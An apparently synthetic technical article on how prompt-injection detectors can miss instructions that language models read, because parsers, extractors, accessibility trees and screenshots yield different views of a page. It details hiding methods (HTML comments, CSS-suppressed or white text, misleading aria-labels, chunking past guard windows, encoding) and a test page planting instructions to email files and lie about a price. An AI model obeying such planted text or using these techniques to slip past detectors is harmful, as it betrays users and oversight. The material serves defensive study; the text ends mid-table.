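# Parsing mismatches between what prompt injection detectors scan and what language models read

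## How one document reaches a person, a detector and a model

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes instructions into a web page, an email, a PDF or other content, and the model reads them while doing a task for someone else. The user is innocent and often the victim, unlike in direct prompt injection, where a hostile user types the instructions into the ordinary interface. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with early work in 2023 that demonstrated the indirect form across applications built on language models. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that when a chatbot looks up documents before it answers, one planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

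Developers often respond to prompt injection with a detector, which is a classifier, guard model or set of rules that checks whether content contains an injection. A detector can check only what it receives, and software can turn the same file into text or pixels in several ways. A single page can therefore exist in three versions. The displayed view is what a person sees. The scanned view is the exact text or image given to the detector. The model's view is the exact text or image placed in the model's context, which is the input the model uses to produce its next output.

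An attacker can hide an instruction from people when the displayed view differs from the model's view, and can get it past a detector that would have recognised it when the scanned view differs from the model's view. A page can have either problem without the other. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a clear case of the first. In July 2026 someone opened an issue in the public code repository of Google's Gemini CLI. Maintainers saw an ordinary bug report about API keys. The raw text, which the project's AI agents receive, also contained an HTML comment (a note in a page's source that browsers do not display) with an instruction for one of those agents to copy a secret access token to a place where later steps could leak it.

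### Why a model can obey text it should only read

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, the fragments that software cuts text into. Gupta and Tembey (2026) explain in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved web page all go into that sequence, and that the same layers of the network process all of it. The architecture does not separate instructions from data. Developers use role tags to label where each passage comes from, such as the user or a tool, and train models to give tool text less authority, but the tags are also tokens in the same sequence.

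Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role tags affect a model's internal activations. They trained probes, small classifiers that read those activations, on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, so the style of the passages outweighed their labels. The paper also reports 1,000 attempts to leak data through an agent, a model that calls tools, such as a browser or an email search, and acts on the results. The success rate rose from 2% when the injected text registered least strongly as user text to 70% when it registered most strongly. This second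 result is a correlation, but it fits the first, and together they indicate that an instruction on a web page can gain a user's authority by sounding like a user.

Injected prompts do not always succeed. Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 of them against each of two open-weight models, after strengthening some attacks that had failed at first, and 800 succeeded on one model and 569 on the other. They therefore distinguish the presence of an injection, which most detectors look for, from the success of an attack.

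### What a detector does and where it sits

A typical detector takes a piece of text and outputs a score for how likely it is to contain an injection. Other software compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors in a common arrangement where a small classifier screens every tool output before the agent adds it to the context. If an output is flagged, the system either drops it or stops the task and asks a person.

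A detector may scan the raw file. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier for browsing agents that examines raw web content and ignores any summary another model has added, because an attacker could have influenced the summary.

The detector may instead scan extracted text, which in practice is often whatever a tool returns. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a gate that intercepts the "raw tool return" and blocks it, flags it or quotes it as data. If the tool has already converted HTML into plain text, this "raw" return is the plain text.

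The last position is the finished prompt. *LivePI* (2026) places a pattern matcher where the software builds the prompt, just before it calls the model. The software first converts the prompt into a structured input for the matcher, so a conversion still separates what the matcher scans from what the model reads. The methods that Gupta and Tembey compared avoid this by reading the model's internal activations. They therefore work on the model's view of the text, but only an operator with access to the model's internals can use them. A filter that checks only what the user types cannot catch an indirect injection.

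Recall is the share of real injections that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Zhang and colleagues report that their detector had a precision of 0.978 and a recall of 0.841 (F1 0.904) on their own benchmark of web pages. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 had slightly better precision, 0.983, but a recall of 0.221 (F1 0.360).

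F1 depends on the proportion of injections in the test set, and real traffic contains few. Suppose that one page in a thousand carries an injection and that a detector has 84% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of 100,000 pages, it catches 84 injections and raises 999 false alarms, so about one flag in thirteen is correct. Liu therefore compares detectors at the threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate. At that setting, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code questions, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which consists of agents' tool outputs. At its default threshold, PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a harmless message confirming a password change. Liu attributes the difference between the benchmarks to training, because detectors work on inputs similar in form to their training data. Switching a detector's input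 from raw HTML to extracted text, or back, may therefore change its accuracy even when the attack stays the same.

A more basic limit on these figures is that a benchmark computes recall only over the text it gives the detector. If an injection reaches the model but is not in that text, the benchmark does not count it as a miss.

### One web page, from server to prompt

When a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, the ingestion stack (all the software that converts the page before the model receives it) first fetches the page. The page can already differ at this step, because a server can send different pages to different visitors. The *web fetch* tool in OpenClaw, an agent system, sends headers resembling those of the Chrome browser. It also keeps a copy for 15 minutes by default, so the agent may work from an older version than the one on the user's screen. A detector that fetches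 the page itself may get yet another version.

A program called a parser then interprets the file's structure. For a web page, it turns the HTML source into a tree of headings, paragraphs, links and images. A browser then runs scripts that may add text to the tree or remove it, but many fetching tools skip this step. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the tool does not support sites that JavaScript renders dynamically, so text that a script writes can appear on a person's screen and never reach the model.

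After parsing, the file takes separate routes to the person and the model. The browser renders it as the picture a person sees, applying the page's CSS style rules, which set colours and sizes and can hide an element entirely. Extraction turns the file into text for software, often ignoring those rules and making its own cuts. OpenClaw runs a program called Readability, which tries to keep the main content and discard the rest. Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, inspected Anthropic's coding assistant as it ran and found that it converted HTML into Markdown, a simple text format, and cut the result at 100 KB.

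Extraction can also add material. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* suggests that in Claude Code, style rules took up all the space allowed for page content, while the fetch tool in Anthropic's API returned no style rules. The test relied on Claude's own account of what it received, which is weak evidence about exact text.

Some systems put a second model between the page and the main model. Claude Code's web fetch tool gives the converted page and a question to a small, fast model, and the main model usually receives only the answer. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by the web-scraping company Zyte, calls the tool "lossy by design". Because the two models read different text, a detector that scans only the answer has not scanned what the small model read.

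The detectors in Liu's test accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, too few for even an average web page, which Anthropic puts at about 2,500 tokens. It puts a large documentation page at about 25,000. The software must either cut the page short, which leaves the rest unscanned, or split it. Zhang and colleagues split long pages into chunks that do not overlap and flag the whole page if any chunk looks malicious. They leave to future work attacks that a detector could recognise only by considering distant parts of a page together. Splitting also makes false alarms more likely. A 25,000-token page makes 49 chunks of 512 tokens, and if each chunk had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of a false alarm for the whole page would be 39%.

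Finally, the software assembles the prompt by adding role tags and perhaps a title or web address, trimming the text to fit a limit, and putting everything into a set format. This step can alter the injected text. AgentDojo writes tool outputs in YAML, which splits long passages across lines, so Liu could not reliably find the injections by searching for their original wording. Liu instead compared each output with the output of the same call in a clean environment. A detector that looks for exact phrases could also miss those split by line breaks.

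### Saxton's council page

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tried a small version of this on a real system. In September 2026, Saxton published a fake council page listing bin collection prices and days, with six instructions for any AI assistant that read it. The instructions were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell the user that a £52 subscription was free.

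| Where Saxton put the instruction | On a person's screen | In the text the model received |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | No | No |
| Block that CSS suppresses | No | Yes |
| White text on a white background | No | Yes |
| Alt text (an image's written description) | Not normally | No |
| One-pixel element marked as hidden from screen readers | No | Yes |
| Visible note to AI assistants | Yes | Yes |

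The extractor kept the page's text and ignored its styling, so the suppressed block and the white text came through in the same form as the collection days. It left out the comment and the alt text because neither counts as text in the page's tree. Other stacks treat the same elements differently. The comment in the Gemini CLI issue reached the agents because they received the raw source. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) therefore defines "hidden" relative to a specified view and does not treat metadata as inherently hidden.

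Saxton describes no detector on the page text, but the counts show how many instructions one would have received from each version of the page. A detector scanning the raw HTML would have received all six, two more than the model. A detector scanning a screenshot would have received one. A detector scanning the extracted text would have received the same four as the model, with no indication that three of them had been invisible to people.

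Saxton asked about the bins in three ways: from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. Each time, the model gave the right prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not act on them. Saxton checked afterwards and found no new files or tasks, no sent email and no extra agents.

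This is one person's test of one set of tools on one page. The same extractor should give the same result on the same HTML. The refusals are less certain to repeat, since they depend on the model and the wording. When Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 attacks from GitHub against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Recognising an injection doesn't guarantee a refusal either. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues on a small model, Qwen3-8B. In 47% of the 634 turns in which a probe had detected an injection, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

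Saxton calls such a refusal "a behaviour, not a control" and relies on a program outside the model. Once any part of the system has read a web page, that program blocks it from writing, sending or running anything for the rest of the run.

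## What counts as a parsing mismatch

Some notation makes comparisons like the one for Saxton's council page exact. For a document $D$, write $S(D)$ for the scanned view and $M(D)$ for the model's view, and treat each as a collection of passages. A blind spot is whatever $M(D)$ contains and $S(D)$ lacks. Surplus text is the reverse:

$$\text{blind spot} = M(D) \setminus S(D) \qquad\qquad \text{surplus text} = S(D) \setminus M(D)$$

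An injection in a blind spot reaches the model unchecked. Surplus text never reaches the model, but an instruction in it can still trigger a false alarm.

Mismatches are judged by passage rather than by word because two programs can extract the same words in different orders. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, describe a two-column PDF that a person reads row by row and some extractors read column by column. If an instruction is continuous in $M(D)$ but scattered in $S(D)$, the detector has not received it, and the case counts as a blind spot.

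Lost evidence is harder to spot. The words in $S(D)$ and $M(D)$ match, but the signs that someone hid them, such as colour or position, were lost before the detector ran. The two views may be the same string, so only the original file can reveal the loss. Lost evidence still counts as a parsing mismatch because a parser causes it.

$M(D)$ is shorthand, since the document alone does not determine what the model receives. Liu and Ming put the same PDFs through official APIs, cloud backends, web chat products and local software running nominally the same models. They found that the misleading text a model received depended mainly on the ingestion stack. A company that switches to another PDF library can therefore create a blind spot without changing the detector or the model.

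### Hidden from a person or hidden from a detector

Liu and Ming formalise the gap between what a person sees and what the model reads. They write $V(D)$ for the claims a person can see in a document $D$ and $X_e(D)$ for the claims an extractor $e$ returns. Extraction is sound if $X_e(D)$ contains no material claim that is absent from $V(D)$ or contradicts it. It is complete if it omits nothing from $V(D)$ that would change the outcome of the task.

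White text on a white background breaks soundness because the extractor returns words that no person can see. A detector that scans the same $X_e(D)$ as the model still receives those words, as the counts for Saxton's page showed. It may misclassify the instruction, but parsing has not removed the instruction from its input. If the detector scans a screenshot instead, the white text falls into a blind spot.

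An instruction can also be visible to the user and still escape the detector. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which tests vision-language models as guards for web agents, notes that software can recover text from a screenshot's pixels only with optical character recognition (OCR) or a vision model. A text-only detector has neither, so it can't read instructions that an agent sees only in screenshots.

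The table gives one example of each combination. "Yes" means that the instruction is in that party's view.

| Person | Detector | Model | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Visible note to AI assistants; detector and model both read extracted text | No mismatch |
| No | Yes | Yes | White text; detector and model both read extracted text | Hidden from the person only; colour lost as evidence |
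| Yes | No | Yes | Words in a picture; the model reads a screenshot, the detector reads text | Blind spot |
| No | No | Yes | HTML comment; the model reads raw source, the detector reads extracted text | Blind spot |
| Yes | Yes | No | Text that a script adds; the detector scans a browser's screenshot, the model's fetch tool runs no scripts | Surplus text |
| No | Yes | No | HTML comment; the detector scans raw source, the model reads extracted text | Surplus text |
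| Yes | No | No | Words in a picture; detector and model both read text only | Cannot affect this model |
| No | No | No | HTML comment; detector and model both read extracted text | Cannot affect this model |

The HTML comment appears three times with three different results, so calling it "hidden text" leaves open whether a given detector will receive it.

Surplus text matters because hidden text is often innocent. Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion* notes that legitimate emails contain a lot of it, in footers, accessibility markup and template leftovers, and that flagging all of it would give analysts too many false positives. Mimecast has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells a product that it says can tell harmless hidden text from malicious hidden text, but anyone can confirm that legitimate emails contain hidden text by opening the source of a marketing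 email. If the ingestion stack strips that text out, a detector that scans it will raise alarms about words the model never reads.

Flattening a PDF to text discards coordinates, fonts and the setting that makes text invisible, all of which can show that an instruction was hidden. It is less clear how much these signs would help a detector. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with a hidden instruction. Meta's PromptGuard received only the extracted text and flagged 25.2% of the injected files in the test set. A hybrid detector that combined the text with features of the PDF's structure flagged 971 of 973, but also wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files.

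That comparison overstates the value of structural evidence, because some of the hybrid's lead comes from having trained on files from the same generator, which PromptGuard had not. Two models that learned from structure alone did badly, with F1 scores of 0.502 and 0.651. Signs of hiding seem to help a detector that also has the words, but to be weak evidence without them. PromptGuard's low recall probably came mostly from misjudging the hidden text, not from failing to receive it, since the benchmark's checks confirmed that raw extraction exposed that text in every injected file.

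### What a blind spot does to recall

Let $c$ be the share of injections that appear in the scanned view, and $r$ the detector's recall on those. Overall recall is the product. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the injections reaching a model also appear in the scanned view and that the detector flags 95% of those:

$$\text{overall recall} = c \times r = 0.70 \times 0.95 = 0.665$$

The detector misses 33.5% of all injections because it never receives 30% and misclassifies another 3.5%. A perfect classifier would raise overall recall from 66.5% to only 70%, while giving the existing classifier everything the model reads would raise it to 95%. Recall measured only on the scanned text would be 95% both before and after this change.

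The calculation assumes that the detector flags a document only because of the injection, but a real detector might flag something else on the page and be right by chance. It also assumes that the classifier would do equally well on the injections that had not been reaching it, which may be more unusual in form than the ones it already receives.

### The same-input test

Defenders often don't know why a detector missed an injection. Giving the detector the model's exact input helps identify the cause. If the verdict changes from "clean" to "injection", a difference between what the detector scanned and what the model read caused the miss. If the verdict stays "clean", the classifier fails to recognise the injection even with the right input, and a new parser alone won't fix that.

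An unchanged verdict does not prove that the views matched, since a system may hide the injection from a classifier that would have missed it anyway. A changed verdict does not prove that words were missing either. BrowseSafe++, a later benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, kept the full injection in every version of a page, yet recall was 13.69 to 15.91 points lower on Markdown. The defender should therefore also search $S(D)$ for the injected passage. If the passage is there, the format changed the verdict, and the remedy may be to train the detector on that format.

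Paraphrase is not a parsing mismatch. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes three detectors that scanned the whole of an instruction written in harmless-sounding words inside an ordinary document. They scored it 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Surrounding the instruction with a coherent, innocent document lowered the score from the detector that gave 0.070, while meaningless padding of the same length raised it.

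Legal language causes a similar problem. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) reports a test with 504 sentences designed to separate how an instruction sounds from what it does. Most detectors barely distinguished injected instructions in contracts from harmless directives written in the same style, and five scored the harmless ones higher on average. The best detector, Wolf Defender, separated the two by 27.9 points but was still not accurate enough to deploy. Giving these detectors the same input as the model would not improve their results, because they already had it.

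**Encoded text** is a borderline case. Sometimes a detector and a model receive the same cipher text, and the detector passes it as gibberish but the model decodes it. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes this as a common failure of guardrails. By the same-input test, it is a classifier failure. It becomes a parsing mismatch if a tool in the ingestion stack decodes the text after the detector has run, because the plain instruction is then in $M(D)$ but not in $S(D)$. The case is less clear when the model writes the decoded instruction into its working notes and reads it back on the next step, because the plain instruction is then in the model's context, where a detector that screens only incoming documents will not scan it.

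*Broken-Token* proposes a defence that needs no decoding. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, build their vocabularies from ordinary language, so they split enciphered text into many more, shorter tokens. A detector can therefore treat a low average number of characters per token as a warning.

**Truncation** is a parsing mismatch because the software cuts text from the detector's copy of a page that the model still reads. The detector cannot accept the model's full input, so the test can be run on the part that the software cut off instead. Splitting the page into chunks is a borderline case, since the detector scans every word but never all of them together. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an instruction can get past several guard models this way when the protected model's context is far larger than the guard's window.

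**A tokenizer that splits words differently** is also a borderline case, though closer to paraphrase. Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *The TokenBreak Attack*, found that small spelling changes could defeat detectors using two common kinds of tokenizer, BPE and WordPiece, but not those using a third, Unigram, while the target still understood the text. This resembles a parsing mismatch because the detector and the model split the text differently. But they receive the same characters, and the definition of $S(D)$ covers only the exact text, not how it is split into tokens. Changing the detector's input can't fix the fault either, because the detector has a different vocabulary and cannot accept the model's tokens. The detector's tokenizer has to be replaced, which usually means replacing the detector.

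### Intrusion detection and malware scanning

Security engineers faced this problem long before language models. A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic bound for other machines and infers what each machine will receive. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) showed two ways this inference can be wrong. In evasion, the destination accepts a packet that the detection system rejects, which corresponds to a blind spot. In insertion, the detection system accepts a packet that the destination rejects, which corresponds to surplus text.

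Insertion could hide attacks as well as cause false alarms. Many detection systems of the time searched traffic for a fixed string, so an attacker could break the match by adding characters that only the detection system would accept. Extra text could affect an injection detector similarly. *Confidently Wrong* reports that, for one detector, an innocent document lowers the score of an instruction inside it. If so, innocent text that only the detector receives could hide an instruction that both the detector and the language model receive. Ptacek and Newsham observed that a detection system that rejects more malformed packets is less vulnerable to insertion but more vulnerable to evasion.

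In some of Ptacek and Newsham's cases, the packets alone did not determine what the destination would read. When two fragments of a packet overlapped with different contents, Windows NT kept the older data, while 4.4BSD in some positions kept the newer. A detection system therefore needed to know which operating system the destination ran. Ptacek and Newsham tested four commercial products, and none handled fragmented packets correctly. Their method was similar to the later same-input test. They first sent the attack in plain form to confirm that each product recognised it, and they usually had the target machine print what it had received, so that they could tell a wrong reconstruction from a missing signature.

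In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (2012), Jana and Shmatikov extended the argument from packets to files. They used the term "semantic gap" for the difference between how a scanner and an application read the same file. Some of their attacks made the scanner mistake the file's type, and others made it misread the structure of a file whose type it had right. They found 45 such attacks, and each of the 36 antivirus scanners they tested was vulnerable to some of them. None of the attacks altered the malicious code. In one case, they blanked a single name in an infected Word file. ClamAV found no valid macro projects in the file and missed the virus, while Microsoft Office opened the document and ran the virus.

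Jana and Shmatikov also explained why a better parser is such a poor remedy. Applications accept malformed files, and each repairs them in its own way, so a scanner protecting many machines has to reproduce every application's reading, bugs included. In the notation used here, a detector that guards $n$ ingestion stacks has no blind spots only if

$$S(D) \supseteq M_1(D) \cup M_2(D) \cup \dots \cup M_n(D)$$

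When a detector scans the output of several stacks, any passage that only one of them extracts is surplus text for the others, so wider coverage causes more false alarms. Confusion over file types was a problem for scanners in 2012 and has persisted since. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how changing a few bytes made Magika, an open-source program that identifies file types, send infected documents to the wrong scanner, and how such files got past Google's production system.

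The 70% in the calculation above has a real counterpart in PDF malware. Malicious PDFs usually carry JavaScript, so many detectors extract the script and classify it. In *Extract Me If You Can* (2016), Carmony, Zhang and colleagues tapped into Adobe Reader to record the scripts it ran, and compared them with the output of existing tools on 163,306 files. Version 11 of Reader ran JavaScript from 1,443 malicious files. The extraction tool behind a detector called PJScan extracted nothing from 429 of them, about 30%. Another tool, jsunpack-n, extracted nothing from only 11, apparently because its developers had written it with many evasion tricks in mind.

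A detector that classifies scripts can't classify one it never receives, so PJScan could catch at most about 70% of those files. Carmony and colleagues measured its detection rate at 68%. When they replaced its parser with their extractor from Adobe Reader, the rate rose to 96%, with a classifier they describe as "fairly rudimentary". The 68% and the 429 files may not come from exactly the same sample, but 68% is close enough to 70% to suggest that nearly all of PJScan's misses were files whose scripts it never received.

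### What carries over to language models

A prompt injection detector, too, has to work from what the language model will read, and a standard or specification is a poor guide to that. What a program reads can also change between versions. Carmony and colleagues found 328 files whose JavaScript ran only in the newer of two Adobe Reader releases, and 21 whose JavaScript ran only in the older one. An ingestion stack built from several separately updated libraries is probably no more consistent.

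Ptacek and Newsham's detection systems had to infer what happened inside distant machines, but the operator of a language model can often give the detector a copy of what the model reads. $M(D)$ is a finite piece of text or an image that the operator's own software puts together, and that software can pass it on, much as Jana and Shmatikov suggested that applications pass their parsed files to a scanner. A customer of a hosted service usually can't do this because, as Liu and Ming note, such services do not ordinarily show the text they extract.

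Prompt injection differs from the Adobe Reader case in what counts as an attack. Adobe Reader follows fixed rules, so Carmony and colleagues could record whether it ran a script when opening a file. A language model has no fixed grammar for instructions. The sentence "send the form to the address below" may be information on one page and an injection on another, and the model may obey it on one run and ignore it on the next. *Beyond the Verdict* accounts for this in its definitions by judging each screenshot together with the user's request, because the same words can serve one request and subvert another. A detector with a perfect copy of the page may therefore still be unable to identify an attack without the user's request.

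This limits what a shared parser can achieve, because it raises $c$, the share of injections that the detector receives, but $r$ still depends on the classifier. PJScan had a low $c$ and a good $r$, so it needed little more than a new parser. The detectors in the contract study already had the full text, and most still could not tell an attack from an ordinary clause.

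## Web pages: source code, extracted text and the accessibility tree

Software can give a model a web page as raw HTML, extracted text, Markdown, a screenshot, or the accessibility tree that a browser builds for screen readers. Each form keeps some hidden text and drops the rest. Browser documentation and tests are detailed enough to predict most of these differences.

### How a browser decides what to draw

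web.dev's *Understand the critical path*, a guide for web developers, lists the steps. The browser parses the HTML into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree in which each element, such as a paragraph or a link, is a node with its text beneath it. It parses the CSS style rules into a second tree and runs any scripts that alter either one. It then combines the two into a render tree, works out where everything fits on the page, and paints the pixels.

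According to web.dev's *Render-tree Construction, Layout, and Paint*, the render tree omits DOM nodes with nothing to draw, such as script and meta tags, and nodes that a style rule sets to `display:none`. Text hidden in other ways stays in the render tree. The browser lays out text with `opacity:0` and paints it fully transparent, and it paints white text even on a white background. CSS can also display text that has no node in the DOM. Copes, in *The rendering pipeline*, gives the example of a rule that puts a euro sign before every price.

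An extractor that only parses HTML produces a DOM but doesn't apply the page's CSS, so it can't distinguish a paragraph that CSS hides from a visible one. The HTML may not show that the paragraph is hidden, because the paragraph may have only a class name, while the rule that hides that class is in a separate file the extractor never downloads. To apply the rules, the extractor would have to do much of what a browser does.

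### textContent and innerText

Browser scripts can read an element's text through `textContent`, which ignores CSS, or `innerText`, which takes it into account. The *Node* page on MDN, a reference site for web developers, defines `textContent` as the joined text of everything under an element except comments. It includes the code inside script and style tags. MDN's *HTMLElement* page describes `innerText` as roughly what a user would get by selecting the element with the cursor and copying it. Reading `innerText` can be slow because it makes the browser update its layout.

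MDN illustrates the difference between `textContent` and `innerText` with a paragraph containing a block of style rules, a sentence that those rules put into capitals, and the words "HIDDEN TEXT" with `display:none`. `textContent` returns the style rules as code, the sentence as typed, and the hidden words. `innerText` returns only the sentence, in capitals. If a detector scans the `innerText` and a model reads the `textContent`, the detector misses the hidden words that the model reads.

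`innerText` removes only some hidden text. A file of browser tests in the source code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, checks that it drops comments, alt text, CSS-generated text and any parts of an element hidden with `display:none` or `visibility:hidden`, but keeps text with `opacity:0`. White text on a white background should also remain, as it would if a person selected and copied it.

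If a script reads the `innerText` of an element that the browser isn't rendering, the browser returns the element's `textContent` instead. An extractor that reads each element's `innerText` separately therefore includes the text of a `display:none` block, while one that reads the whole page in one call omits it. As a result, a detector and a model can receive different text from the same page in the same browser, even when both extractors use `innerText`.

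Browsers mostly agree on how innerText handles text hidden with display:none or visibility:hidden. Proskuryakov (2022), in *innerText doesn't return display:none or visibility:hidden text*, closed a report about WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, because all current browsers behaved alike. Browsers have differed on clipped boxes. The Chromium tests expect innerText to return text in a box of zero width or height, but according to a note in the test file, Chrome skipped it. zalan (2022), in *HTMLElement.innerText should return the content of a clipped box*, filed a similar compatibility problem against WebKit.

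### How the accessibility tree is built

*Building Browser Agents* (2025) explains why an agent might use the accessibility tree instead of source code or plain text. In its example, a single text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes up more than 100 lines of HTML, most of it containers and decoration. Chrome's accessibility tree reduces this to the element's role, label, description and current state.

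W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, describes how browsers make this tree. The browser takes information from the DOM and creates a parallel set of objects for screen readers and similar tools. Each object has a role, such as button or heading, and most have a name, which is a plain string. Leaving aside some special cases, the browser takes the name from the first of these sources that supplies one:

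1. other elements on the page that the `aria-labelledby` attribute points to
2. the element's own `aria-label` attribute
3. a label built into HTML, such as an image's alt text
4. the element's contents, including text that CSS generates
5. a tooltip

ARIA is a set of attributes that describe a page to assistive technology. Because `aria-label` takes precedence over an element's contents, a button that displays "Cancel" can have the name "Confirm order" in the accessibility tree. A detector scanning a screenshot would receive "Cancel", while an agent reading the tree would receive "Confirm order".

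The accessibility tree leaves out text under `display:none` or `visibility:hidden`, but W3C does not count text as hidden if it is transparent, positioned off the screen, or behind another object. Developers often depend on this. *Hiding and updating content*, by Boxhall, Gash and Kearney, explains that screen readers can still read text that is invisible but not explicitly hidden, so a developer can use it to describe in words what sighted users learn from the layout.

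Text with the attribute `aria-hidden`, by contrast, appears on the screen but not in the accessibility tree, according to the University of Illinois' *Hiding Content Techniques*.

Text hidden from the accessibility tree can also enter it as part of another element's name. W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* includes a heading under `display:none` that is absent from the tree but still supplies the name of a second heading, which points to it with `aria-labelledby`. Browsers have differed in how much hidden text they include in such names. Igalia's *Accessible name computation in Chromium chapter III* (2023) describes a hidden block of four letters, two of which were also hidden individually. WebKit produced the name "d", Firefox "abcd" and Chrome "bcd". The 2026 draft requires browsers to include everything under the hidden element, as Firefox did. In 2023, a detector running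 on WebKit would have missed two letters that an agent running on Chrome received, and an attacker could have used the same difference to hide a whole sentence from the detector.

### What survives in each version of a page

The table combines these rules and splits plain extracted text into `textContent`, which ignores CSS, and `innerText`, which applies it. "Likely" and "unlikely" mark entries inferred from a general rule because no documentation or test covers the exact case.

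| Where the text is | Raw HTML | textContent | innerText | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under `display:none` | Yes | Yes | No, unless read directly | Likely | No, unless a label points to it | No |
| Under `visibility:hidden` | Yes | Yes | No | Likely | No, unless a label points to it | No |
| Under `opacity:0` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely | Yes | No |
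| In a near-zero font size | Yes | Yes | Likely | Likely | Likely | No |
| In a clipped box of zero size | Yes | Yes | Browsers differ | Likely | Likely | No |
| Off the screen | Yes | Yes | Likely | Likely | Yes | No |
| In the background's colour | Yes | Yes | Likely | Likely | Likely | No |
| HTML comment | Yes | No | No | Tools differ | No | No |
| Alt text | Yes | No | No | Tools differ | Yes | Not normally |
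| `aria-label` | Yes | No | No | Unlikely | Yes, if the element can have a name | No |
| Meta tag | Yes | No | No | Tools differ | Unlikely | No |
| Data attribute | Yes | No | No | Unlikely | No | No |
| Generated by CSS | As code, if at all | As code, if at all | No | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| Written by a script | As code, if at all | If scripts run | If scripts run | If scripts run | Yes | Yes |
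| Drawn, but marked `aria-hidden` | Yes | Yes | Likely | Likely | No | Yes |

The Markdown column is the least certain because there is no common standard for converting HTML to Markdown. Its entries assume a converter that works from the DOM and ignores CSS. Markdown's image syntax has a place for alt text, which a converter may fill or leave empty. Some tools also copy a page's title and description from its meta tags, and HTML comments can pass into the Markdown.

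"As code, if at all" means that the page's source may contain the style rule or script that produces the text, but not necessarily the words in readable form. A script can encode the words, or the server can keep the script in a separate file. The rows for CSS-generated and script-written text apply only when none of the other methods hides that text.

Saxton's council page matches the `textContent` column, since the model received the suppressed block and the white text but not the comment or the alt text.

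### Which pairings leave a blind spot

Comparing two columns shows what happens when a detector scans one version of a page and an agent reads another. "Suppressed" means hidden with `display:none` or `visibility:hidden`, and "invisible" means transparent, tiny, off-screen or the same colour as the background.

| Detector scans | Agent reads | Blind spot | Surplus text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | textContent, no scripts run | None | Comments, alt text, ARIA labels, meta tags, data attributes |
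| Raw HTML | Accessibility tree | Text from scripts or separate style files | Suppressed text, comments, meta tags, data attributes |
| textContent | Raw HTML | Comments, alt text, ARIA labels, meta tags, data attributes | None |
| innerText | textContent | Suppressed text | None |
| innerText | Accessibility tree | Alt text, ARIA labels, CSS-generated text | Text marked `aria-hidden` |
| Accessibility tree | textContent | Suppressed text, text marked `aria-hidden` | Alt text, ARIA labels, CSS-generated text |
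| Accessibility tree | Screenshot | Text marked `aria-hidden` | Invisible text, alt text, ARIA labels |
| Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Invisible text, alt text, ARIA labels | Text marked `aria-hidden` |

Raw HTML is the most complete format, but it also contains the most surplus text, and an agent that runs a browser can still read text that was never in the source. Using the accessibility tree instead creates different gaps, because the tree adds labels and generated text but omits suppressed text. The mismatch between `innerText` and `textContent` is probably the easiest to create by accident, since a programmer could reasonably call either one "the page text".

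The pairings also assume that the detector and the agent copy the page at the same moment. If scripts keep adding text to the page, a detector that copies it early can miss text that the agent later reads, even if both use the same extraction method.

### Eight carriers tested on two models

*Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (Verma and Yadav, 2025) tested whether models that summarise web pages would follow instructions hidden in the HTML. The researchers made clean and injected versions of 141 pages, including blogs, product listings and privacy policies, then published all 282 on GitHub Pages and loaded them in an automated browser. Each injected page had an instruction in one randomly chosen place: a `display:none` block, a transparent block, a comment, a script tag, a meta description, alt text, an ARIA label, or a custom attribute in encoded form.

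Verma and Yadav gave Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B IT both the full HTML and the visible text of each page and asked for a one-paragraph summary. They then read the summaries to decide when a model had followed the injected instruction. One instruction, placed in a meta tag, led a model to summarize customer reviews in pirate speech.

| Carrier | Successes on Llama 4 Scout | Successes on Gemma 9B IT |
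|---|---|---|
| Meta tag | 17 | 6 |
| Comment | 12 | 7 |
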